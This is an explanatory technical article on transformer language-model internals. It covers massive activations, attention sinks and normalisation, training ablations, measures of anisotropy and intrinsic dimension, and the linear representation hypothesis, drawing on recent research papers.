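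### Why first tokens and delimiters set it off

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text to separate the effect of a token's position from that of its meaning. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens (99.65%) developed massive activations there. The proportion was between 98.4% and 99.93% in all seven models they tested. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Tokens that developed massive activations at the start rarely did so at later positions.

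Position matters because the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map. If V and O are the value and output matrices of a head, the block's output for a normalised first-token vector x is

Σ O V x, summed over the heads

This map is the same for every text, whereas later tokens receive a mixture of vectors that depends on the tokens before them. Training can therefore shape the early layers to turn first tokens towards s. A fixed map makes this alignment easier to learn, but it does not by itself explain why nearly 32,000 different embeddings end up close to one direction.

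Full stops and newlines reach the same direction because their early attention output resembles that of a first token. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm gains, so their normalised vectors are unusually long. Many early attention heads at a delimiter's position therefore put most of their weight on the delimiter itself, regardless of the preceding text. The attention output is then close to what it would be if the delimiter started the text, and the same fixed map moves the delimiter towards s.

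The causal mask helps explain where massive activations appear in language models, but they can also arise without it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, where every piece of an image can attend to every other. They occurred in fixed coordinates of the activation vector but at varying places in the image.

### What the next block receives

A massive value looks very different after normalisation. Take a residual vector with d = 4,096 whose entries are 2,557, −1,507 and 0.2 for the remaining 4,094 coordinates. These are close to the averages in LLaMA2-7B. With all gains equal to one, RMSNorm divides the vector by

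√((2,557² + 1,507² + 4,094 × 0.2²)/4,096) ≈ 46.4

RMSNorm turns the two massive values into about 55 and −32.5, and the others into about 0.004. No entry can exceed √d, here 64, so the next block never receives a number in the thousands. If the vector had no massive values and every entry were 0.2, RMSNorm would turn each entry into 1, about 230 times as large as the 0.004 entries here.

Different tokens with massive activations therefore give the next block nearly identical inputs. The 4,094 small entries supply only 0.002% of the vector's squared length, so reversing the sign of every one would give a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is still 0.99996. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of such tokens differed before the amplifying block and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. RMSNorm also removes most of the 5.5% variation between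 texts, since multiplying both massive values by the same factor hardly changes the normalised vector.

The small entries remain in the residual stream, so after a late block cancels the massive values, later components can read the small entries at normal size. Until then, a few tokens with massive values can badly distort an estimate of how many dimensions the activations fill.

### From a fixed vector to an attention sink

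An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao and colleagues coined the term in 2023 after finding that language models attend heavily to the first token even when it has little to do with the text.

For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, all of which are linear functions of the normalised residual vector. The score between a reading token and an earlier one is the inner product of the reader's query and the other token's key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax then turns scores z₁, z₂, … into weights:

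weight of token j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot ignore every token at once.

For the normalised vector in the example, the sink's key is approximately 55a − 32.5b, where a and b are the columns of the key matrix for the two massive coordinates. Since a and b are fixed weights, each head computes almost the same key for the sink in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the sink gets the highest score. If 500 tokens have equal scores, each receives 0.2% of the attention, and raising one token's score by 8 increases its share to 86%. In heads where the queries match ordinary keys better, no sink forms.

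The value vectors determine what this attention contributes. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao et al., 2025) found that sink tokens have comparatively small value vectors in LLaMA2-7B, so a head that attends mostly to a sink adds little to the stream. For example, if a sink receives 90% of the attention and its value is close to zero, the head's output is about a tenth as large as it would be if the other tokens shared all the attention in the same proportions. The paper therefore describes the sink as a scaling factor that depends on the context.

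Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret the same contribution as a bias, because it was nearly identical across the tokens reading it. To test this, they trained GPT-2 models in which each head had an extra learned key and value not tied to any token. These models performed as well as standard ones but did not develop massive activations. Adding an ordinary sink token at the start of the text did not prevent massive activations. An explicit bias can therefore replace whatever massive activations contribute to attention, at least in a small model.

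The bias and scaling interpretations are compatible if the sink's value vector is small and constant but the attention weight on it varies. A larger weight then adds slightly more of that constant vector and leaves less attention for the other tokens.

Massive activations may not be the whole cause of sinks even in standard models. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear in layer 7, and Shi and colleagues found clear sinks in layer 8. But they also report a sink in layer 7, where attention runs before the feed-forward block that produces the massive values. They attribute this sink to the direction the first token's vector already has by then.

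### Training models without massive activations

If massive activations are necessary for sinks or for good predictions, preventing them should weaken the sinks or worsen the predictions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, and changing one part of the design or training at a time. They measured the largest activation, the perplexity on web text and the sink ratio (roughly the share of attention heads that focus on the first token).

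The most informative changes are to normalisation. Sandwich normalisation adds another RMSNorm at the end of each block, which limits how much the block can write to the stream. Its QK variant applies the input-side normalisation only to queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with an S-shaped function that acts on each coordinate separately. It limits large values, but one large coordinate cannot shrink the others as it does under RMSNorm.

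| Normalisation | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, QK variant | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

All three alternatives greatly reduced the largest value, while the sink ratio fell only slightly or rose. None made perplexity worse. The small improvements may be noise, since the table gives no spread between training runs, but perplexity should have risen noticeably if the models needed massive activations. With DynamicTanh, the first token still served as the sink even though the model could not normalise massive values into a nearly constant vector. Pre-norm models therefore use massive activations to form sinks, but other models can form sinks without them.

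Other changes to the pre-norm model help to separate the two phenomena further:

| Change | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Older feed-forward design (GELU) | 3,369 | 69.3% | 10.1 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks only | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current vector | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
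| Gate on each head, same for all inputs | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

The quadratic amplifier can't explain every case, because large values also emerged in a model with linear feed-forward blocks and in one with no feed-forward blocks. These values were smaller and built up over several layers. SwiGLU therefore produces massive activations efficiently but isn't necessary for them.

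The gates are the best evidence about what sinks do. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned amount, so it can reduce that output directly. When the gate depended on the current residual vector, sinks and massive activations both nearly disappeared without worsening perplexity. A gate with the same setting for every input left both in place. These results support the idea that a sink lets a head reduce its output when the tokens it can attend to are of little use, which matches the scaling interpretation of An and colleagues.

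Massive activations can also grow while sinks become rarer. When the training loss covered only positions from 1,024 onwards, the largest value rose tenfold and the sink ratio fell to 13%. Conversely, doubling the training data cut the largest value by about half, while the sink ratio rose and perplexity improved. The size of the massive activations therefore does not reliably indicate how strong the sinks are or how good the model is.

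Sinks also depend on the size of the attention heads. Reducing each head from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4.1%, but it made the attention blocks smaller overall and raised perplexity to 11.3. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 512 heads of 8 dimensions, which kept the total number of head dimensions the same, the sink ratio was 11.0%. This fits their geometric explanation, because a small head has less room to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

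### Useful function or by-product?

Removing massive activations ruins a trained model, yet models trained without them predict text equally well. Both results make sense if attention benefits from being able to reduce a head's output, and pre-norm models happen to learn to do this with massive activations. If so, a different design can make them unnecessary. Other findings bear on this explanation or suggest additional functions.

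Shi and colleagues tested how far a model can adapt to losing the vector that supports its sinks. From layer 7 of Qwen3-4B onwards, they zeroed coordinates of the first token's input to attention, starting with those that had the largest RMSNorm gains. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9%. When they fine-tuned the model with the whole vector zeroed, accuracy recovered most of the way, to 62.2%. Much of the dependence therefore seems to lie in weights that have adapted to the vector and can adapt to its absence. In a separate fine-tuning run on mathematics, however, zeroing the whole vector reduced accuracy on school-level problems from 20.3% to 14.6%.

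*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests whether massive activations arise because one stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. The test architecture has two streams. Blocks work mainly in a scratch stream, which they can erase and overwrite. They can only add to the second, protected stream, which the model uses to make its prediction. If the conflict between the two roles caused massive activations, the protected stream should not have contained them.

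The protected stream did contain an outlier. In a model with 290 million parameters, the stream's most extreme coordinate had an average magnitude 7.0 times that of the median coordinate. It was 3.4 times as large at the first token as it was on average, and training with a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised that ratio to 4.7. All versions had similar perplexity. Vemula concludes that the outlier has a function, because the model rebuilt it in the stream that was meant to have none.

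This evidence is weak. The protected stream receives learned copies of the scratch stream, which has an outlier in the same coordinate, so the model may have copied the outlier instead of rebuilding it. The architecture also keeps ordinary attention and RMSNorm, so any need for attention heads to reduce their output remains. The standard model used for comparison had an outlier that was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which by the usual definitions makes it an outlier dimension, not a massive activation. The experiment also used only one training run per design. The result counts against the idea that a conflict between holding working memory and forming the answer causes the outliers, but it hardly affects the case that pre-norm is responsible.

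A more specific proposal is that massive activations protect training. Training updates a model using gradients, which measure how much the prediction error would change if each vector changed. Under the causal mask, every later token that attends to the first token sends a gradient back to it. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found that gradients were consistently largest at the first token, both in models they trained and in existing ones. Most of the excess came through the keys and especially the values.

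RMSNorm can reduce this gradient. If y is the normalised form of x and L is the training loss, the sizes of the gradients satisfy

‖∂L/∂x‖ ≤ (largest gain) × ‖∂L/∂y‖ / RMS(x)

A larger residual vector thus receives a smaller gradient. In the earlier example, massive activations raise RMS(x) from 0.2 to 46.4, which lowers the upper limit on the gradient by a factor of about 230. Chen, Lin and Yao also trained models modified to weaken the gradients passing through the values. Massive activations shrank but sinks remained, as the proposal predicts. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence than finding large gradients and large activations at the same token.

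McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, point out that the inequality depends on the size of the whole vector, not specifically on its largest coordinate. In a model with 51 million parameters, they removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient changed in proportion to 1/RMS(x), whichever coordinate they removed. The largest one accounted for only about 5% of the RMS. In LLaMA2-7B, however, two coordinates supply nearly all of the RMS, so the distinction between the whole vector and its largest coordinates matters much less at that scale. The inequality can explain why a large vector is useful in training, but it sets no upper limit on massive activations, so it can't explain why they stop growing.

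Weight decay appears to be part of the answer. It pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each training step, so the weights that produce large activations shrink unless gradient updates counteract it. When McClendon and colleagues continued training from near the peak, the typical size of activations fell with weight decay and kept rising without it. Across runs with different amounts of decay, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. In the 7B experiments, the largest value also more than tripled without weight decay.

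Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations also help by moving vectors away from the boundaries where a network's nonlinear units change their behaviour, so that a small change to the input is less likely to alter the computation. During language-model pretraining, massive activations rose along with accuracy on inputs with deliberately perturbed token embeddings. This is only a correlation, and many properties of a model change together during training. Sinks may also protect deep models from mixing their tokens too thoroughly, but that would be a benefit of the attention pattern, not of the massive values themselves.

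### How they develop during training

Massive activations are learned during training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracks the ratio of the largest value to the median in nine Pythia models, which EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training. No model had massive activations at initialisation. By the end of training, the ratio had reached 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion one and 3,200 in the 12-billion one. A few values in the smallest model stand out in the same way even though its ratio is well below the usual threshold of 1,000, so a fixed threshold can miss the phenomenon in small models.

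In the first few and last few layers, the ratio of the largest value to the median peaked early in training and then declined. In the middle layers, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the training step and was still rising at the end. A curve with five free parameters per layer fitted these changes closely, with an average R² of 0.984, but a good fit does not identify a cause. McClendon and colleagues also found that the ratio can keep rising while the largest value falls, because the median falls faster, so a rising ratio does not always mean that the largest value is growing.

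Training regularly produces massive activations, but this doesn't settle whether they are useful, since it can produce by-products just as regularly. The coordinates where they appear seem to be arbitrary. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed. The three most extreme coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one model, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. In the first model, these three coordinates held the top ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward. A coordinate number such as 1415 in LLaMA2-7B therefore doesn't carry over to another trained model, even one with the same architecture.

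The choice of optimiser may explain why the large values settle in single coordinates. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, replacing Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring particular axes. The usual activation outliers did not appear. This result supports the Adam hypothesis, and the experiment is close to the direct test that the hypothesis lacked in 2023.

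## How many dimensions do activations fill?

A residual vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, but the vectors the model computes from text could vary in far fewer independent ways. Published estimates for models of this kind range from one dimension to more than two thousand. Much of the disagreement arises because of a few extreme values and because the methods measure different things.

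### Anisotropy and the mean

Anisotropy is the tendency of residual vectors to point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens, which is near zero when the vectors are spread evenly. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that anisotropy persists across the layers of three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). One interpretation was that the vectors occupy a narrow cone and leave most of the space empty.

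Timkey and van Schijndel replied in 2021, in *All Bark and No Bite*, that a few coordinates cause much of the effect. They called these coordinates rogue dimensions. For example, take vectors with 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 vary independently with mean zero and variance one, while the last is always 64. The squared length of such a vector is about 4,095 + 64² = 8,191. In the inner product of two vectors, the last coordinate contributes 4,096 and the other terms largely cancel, so

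cos(x, y) ≈ 4,096 / 8,191 ≈ 0.5

For random directions, a cosine of 0.5 would be 32 standard deviations from zero, but these vectors share only a single constant. Subtracting the mean removes that constant and brings the average cosine down to zero.

Mean-centring doesn't help if the large coordinate varies. Suppose it is 64 for half the tokens and −64 for the rest. Its mean is already zero, so subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged, and the cosines are about 0.5 when the signs match and −0.5 when they differ. The average cosine is close to zero, which the usual measure treats as no anisotropy, even though one coordinate determines almost every cosine. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would fix this, but the result would then depend on the choice of axes. For word embeddings, Mu and Viswanath (2018) proposed subtracting the mean and removing the top principal components,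 which mostly encoded word frequency. This improved performance on other tasks.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) and *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) also link anisotropy to outlier dimensions. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found both in the speech model wav2vec2, where the average cosine similarity was 0.46 and a few coordinates had unusually high means.

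Anisotropy varies widely between models. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last tokens of different prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B but around 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports 0.86 to 0.99 in multilingual models, at the layers where different languages share the most. The two model families that transferred best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic, so anisotropy need not harm a model.

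The mean distorts some measurements, but not all. In the same multilingual comparison, subtracting it changed a score based on nearest neighbours by only 0.003 on average. This is probably because a large common part raises all cosines towards 1 but can leave their order, and therefore the nearest neighbours, unchanged.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio converts the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d from PCA into an effective number of dimensions:

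PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

Four eigenvalues of 1 give a participation ratio of 16/4 = 4. Eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 10,000/9,412, or about 1.06, even though the data still vary in four directions. If one component holds a share s of the total variance, the ratio can't exceed 1/s², however many other components there are. A coordinate with as much variance as the other 4,095 combined therefore limits the ratio to at most 4.

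Anisotropy doesn't imply a low participation ratio. In the example with one coordinate fixed at 64, the average cosine is 0.5, but that coordinate has no variance, so the participation ratio is 4,095.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that estimates from real data can be too high or too low. Noise raises them because it adds variance in every direction. If the true variance is 1 in each of 10 directions and zero elsewhere, the participation ratio is 10, but noise with a variance of only 0.01 in each of 4,096 directions raises it to about 245. Small samples lower the estimates because their eigenvalues are more uneven than the true ones. For n vectors spread evenly over d dimensions, the expected result is roughly nd/(n + d), so 500 vectors in 4,096 dimensions give about 446.

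*Through the Looking Glass* deals with both problems by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between them, rather than within a single set. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it no longer systematically adds to the eigenvalues. This matters when comparing models because the noise variance differed by a factor of 700 between the training runs in that study.

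### One component or two thousand

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded residual vectors for English nouns, verbs and adjectives and counted how many principal components it took to explain 50% and 90% of the variance. Each cell below gives the two counts in that order.

| Model | d | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 113 / 838 | 1 / 1 | 118 / 914 |
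| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 1,952 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 835 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 452 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 216 / 1,129 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 404 / 1,772 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 373 / 1,722 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |

In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single principal component explains at least 90% of the variance in activations. Li and Subramani found that this concentration of variance coincides with extreme activation values. The largest magnitude in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

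A small fraction of tokens can produce such a collapse. If 1% of the vectors have a value of 8,000 in one coordinate, the rest have zero there, and each of the other 1,535 coordinates has a variance of 40, then the first principal component explains 91% of the total variance.

The choice of tokens may account for part of the contrast between models. Massive activations usually occur at the first position in a text. The tokenizers of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 normally put a special marker there, which isn't a noun, verb or adjective, while GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally start with the first word itself. The differences in the table may therefore partly reflect whether the sample includes first tokens.

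The small remainder of the variance can also hold most of the information. Halfway through Qwen2.5 1.5B, a linear probe on German text identified a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, with 93% accuracy and its dictionary form with 71% accuracy, out of more than 24,000 dictionary forms in the data. A single direction could hardly separate that many classes. Variance measures size, so knowing that one component explains 90% of it doesn't determine how much the model can represent in the remaining 10%. But the large values may matter for interventions, since Li and Subramani found that steering was less effective in the layers with the sharpest collapse.

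### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimator

PCA and the participation ratio count straight directions, while intrinsic dimension counts the independent ways a point can move locally without leaving the data. For example, a thread wound through a room has intrinsic dimension one, although it extends in all three directions.

Most studies of language models estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring vectors. The TwoNN estimator, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only two neighbours per vector:

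1. For each of the n vectors, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is always at least 1.
3. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio and divide n by the sum: D = n / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μₙ).

The formula assumes that the points around each vector are spread evenly over a D-dimensional sheet, at least as far as the second neighbour. The volume within distance r is then proportional to r^D. For a given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within that distance, so r₁ is smaller than r₂/m with probability m^(−D). This is also the probability that μ exceeds m, so the average of ln μ is 1/D.

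On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest, but in 20 dimensions it is only 3.5% farther. In high dimensions, the TwoNN estimate therefore depends on small differences between distances. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the estimate, because all distances stay the same. Multiplying every vector by the same number doesn't change it either, because the ratios between distances stay the same.

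A related estimator, the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel, compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distances to all closer ones. Another, GRIDE, compares the distances to two neighbours farther away, such as the 32nd and the 64th, which makes it less sensitive to noise at short distances and lets researchers choose the scale.

### The peak in the middle layers

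Ansuini and colleagues (2019) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations in image classifiers and found that it rises over the early layers and then falls. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) reported a similar rise and fall in transformers for proteins and images. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a peak in the middle layers of language models and interpreted it as a phase in which the models form abstract representations of the text.

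*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replicated this peak in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It applied TwoNN to the last-token vectors of 10,000 100-word Wikipedia passages and repeated the measurement on four more sets of the same size. All six models had a peak in the middle layers, and OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 had another in later layers. Small classifiers trained on the vectors to recognise linguistic properties, such as whether two words had swapped places, tended to do best around the middle peak, but these results were noisy.

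They also tested sentences that differ mainly in structure. In a sentence with four clauses, replacing "and" with "that" puts each clause inside the one before it. From about the middle peak onwards, the nested sentences had a higher estimated dimension in all six models. With only two clauses, the difference was small or absent. The estimates also tended to be higher for longer inputs, so the comparison needed sentences of equal length.

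The peak is less clear on other inputs. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Their estimates were mostly between 5 and 37, for d from 768 to 4,096. The estimates rose and fell distinctly for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, but changed more smoothly and monotonically in the residual stream.

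*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports TwoNN estimates that peak between 19.2 and 22.1 in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. On the same data, MLE estimates peak between 23.1 and 29.8. The TwoNN peak hardly changed between models with d = 768 and models with d = 2,048. Mabrok concludes that the vectors lie on smooth sheets with only 1% to 3% as many dimensions as the full space. Each estimate uses about 1,800 vectors from every position in the sampled passages, so many of the vectors come from the same text and are not independent. The six TwoNN peaks could be similar because of something about language or because the estimates share a bias.

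### Do the estimators measure intrinsic dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that these estimates do not track the true dimension. On artificial data, TwoNN and MLE estimates fell further below the known dimension as that dimension increased. Researchers have long known about this bias and often treat their estimates as lower bounds. If the bias were consistent, a rise in the estimate from one layer to the next would still indicate a rise in the true dimension.

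But Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the true dimension can't rise from layer to layer under conditions that most networks satisfy. They use the pointwise dimension, which describes how quickly the share of data within distance r of a point shrinks as r approaches zero. If the share is proportional to r^D, the dimension is D. The proof relies on each layer being Lipschitz, which means that it increases distances by at most some fixed factor L. All points within distance r of x then end up within distance Lr of the image of x, so the region around the image contains at least as large a share of the data. The share therefore can't shrink faster than before, and the dimension can't increase. Since the estimates do increase in early layers, Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates can't be measuring this dimension, even with a constant bias.

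The theorem limits the dimension of all the tokens' vectors taken together, but most studies of language models use only the last token's vector. The dimension of that vector alone could rise without contradicting the theorem, because attention computes its next value from the vectors of all the earlier tokens too. For example, if 10,000 passages all end in "bank", their last tokens start with the same embedding, a single point with dimension zero, and differ only in later layers.

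Their other argument applies here. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many texts of finite length, and a model can produce only countably many vectors from them. A countable set has pointwise dimension zero, so the exact intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero at every layer, whatever the estimators return.

This is correct, but a dimension estimate can still describe how activations are arranged at the scale of the distances it uses. A million points on a circle also have dimension zero by this definition, yet they look like a curve at any scale larger than the gaps between them. The estimate isn't the dimension of an underlying smooth sheet, and it means little unless the scale is stated.

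Schulte and Rügamer also studied why the estimates rise, using the last tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. For example, if the distances to a vector's two nearest neighbours grow from 1 and 1.2 to 4 and 4.2, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.05. If every vector had these ratios, the TwoNN estimate would rise from 5.5 to 20.5.

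The number of coordinates can't explain this, because it is the same in every layer, and the average cosine hardly changed with depth. The norms did grow, but uniform stretching leaves ratios unchanged, so the vectors must also have spread out in some other way. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely followed the entropy of the PCA eigenvalues:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d), where pᵢ is the share of variance along component i

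The entropy is high when variance is spread over many components and low when a few dominate. Both the entropy and the TwoNN estimate rose in the early layers and fell later. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the middle-layer peak reflects a change in how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. The evidence is a correlation, and the two measures use different information, since entropy depends on the whole dataset and TwoNN only on close neighbours. Still, the match offers a way to interpret the peak without assuming that activations lie on a smooth sheet.

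### The effect of repeated words

The scale of an estimate can change what it measures. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) first compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3 8B. Nouns had a much higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer, perhaps because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, rather than because nouns have more varied meanings. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

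To find out why, they built sets of N = 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns, n, from 1 to 10,000. Each noun then appeared N/n times. They applied GRIDE at neighbourhood scales k from 16 to 512, comparing the k-th neighbour with the one at k/2. Vectors of the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. If a word has more than k examples, all k neighbours can be examples of that word, and the estimate describes how context changes it. If it has k or fewer, the neighbourhood has to include other words. The change therefore begins at

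N/n = k, or n = N/k

At k = 128, this is about 78 different nouns. The formula has no fitted parameters, and it predicted the transition in all eight models and also when Osman and colleagues used MLE.

The effect of vocabulary reverses at this point. Sets with fewer different nouns had higher estimates below it, in the local regime, but lower estimates above it, in the global regime, where estimates rose with the number of nouns up to a plateau at a few thousand. In the original comparison at k = 128, each preposition had about 230 examples on average and each noun fewer than four. The estimate for prepositions therefore mostly reflected variation between examples of the same word, while the estimate for nouns reflected differences between words.

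The middle-layer peak appeared in both regimes, so it is probably not an artefact of repeated words. A sharper second peak appeared in the late layers, but only near the transition. Vectors of the same word clustered less tightly there, so the estimate moved from one regime to the other with depth. Osman and colleagues consider this second peak an artefact. The late peaks that Baroni and colleagues found in three models might have a similar cause, since ordinary text repeats some words far more than others. However, Baroni and colleagues used a much smaller neighbourhood.

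### Few local dimensions, many linear directions

A middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B needs 2,051 components to explain 90% of the variance, while neighbour-based estimates for language models are usually in the tens. Both can be right. Consider a closed curve in 4,096 dimensions:

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 2048t, sin 2048t)

The single number t determines the position on the curve, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is one. But the curve bends into every available direction. Every coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio is 4,096 and 90% of the variance requires 3,687 components. Clusters can also combine a low intrinsic dimension with a high participation ratio, without any curve, if each word's vectors vary in only a few directions and those directions differ from word to word.

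Sampling also affects the estimate. With 500 random points on the curve, most neighbours would be almost at right angles to each other, and TwoNN would return a value well above one. Only a much denser sample would reveal that the points lie on a curve.

Activations with an intrinsic dimension of 20 can need many more than 20 principal components to represent them. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it takes 240 components to capture half the variance. The model may also represent more than 20 features, because a feature that is active in only a few texts may barely affect the variance or the distances between most neighbours. A participation ratio near one may result from only a handful of tokens with massive activations.

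Different measures can also support different conclusions about the same model. Lee and colleagues (2025), cited in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), found that nonlinear intrinsic dimension tracked how models combine word meanings, while linear dimension tracked more superficial properties of the text.

Comparisons between layers or models are more informative than single values, provided they use the same estimator and scale, the same number of vectors, similar texts and the same rule for including first tokens. Participation ratio and TwoNN have the advantage that rotating the residual stream doesn't change them, because rotation preserves eigenvalues and distances. Rescaling individual coordinates can change both measures, so a study that standardises its activations first may get different numbers from one that doesn't.

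## Are concepts stored as directions?

The number of concepts that activations can represent depends both on how many dimensions the activations fill and on the form each concept takes. Most methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that each feature, such as the language of a text or its sentiment, corresponds to a direction in activation space.

The idea comes from word embeddings. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", suggesting that one direction represented gender. The pattern does not hold for all analogies. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues recount that GloVe embeddings reached 75% accuracy on one set of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger set. Elhage, Hume and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in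 general in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

### Reading, writing and adding

The hypothesis combines several claims about a feature:

- A linear probe can read the feature's strength from the activation.
- Adding a vector to the activation strengthens the feature and changes the model's output accordingly.
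- Features add up, so that h ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m, where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ its strength in the text at hand.

None of these guarantees the others. A probe can read information that the model never uses. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that even when activations are sums of feature vectors, the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the feature's own direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along its own direction also picks up 0.6 times the strength of "happy". The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" exactly, because its dot product with the "cat" direction is 1 and with the "happy" direction is 0, yet it points 37 degrees away from the "cat" direction. To read one feature without interference, a probe has to be at right angles to the other features' directions,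 which needn't be at right angles to one another.

Studies sometimes use one vector for several of these purposes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who computed a "refusal direction" as the difference between mean activations on two sets of prompts. They added this vector to activations, which depends on its length as well as its direction, and also removed each activation's component along it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, but they test different claims.

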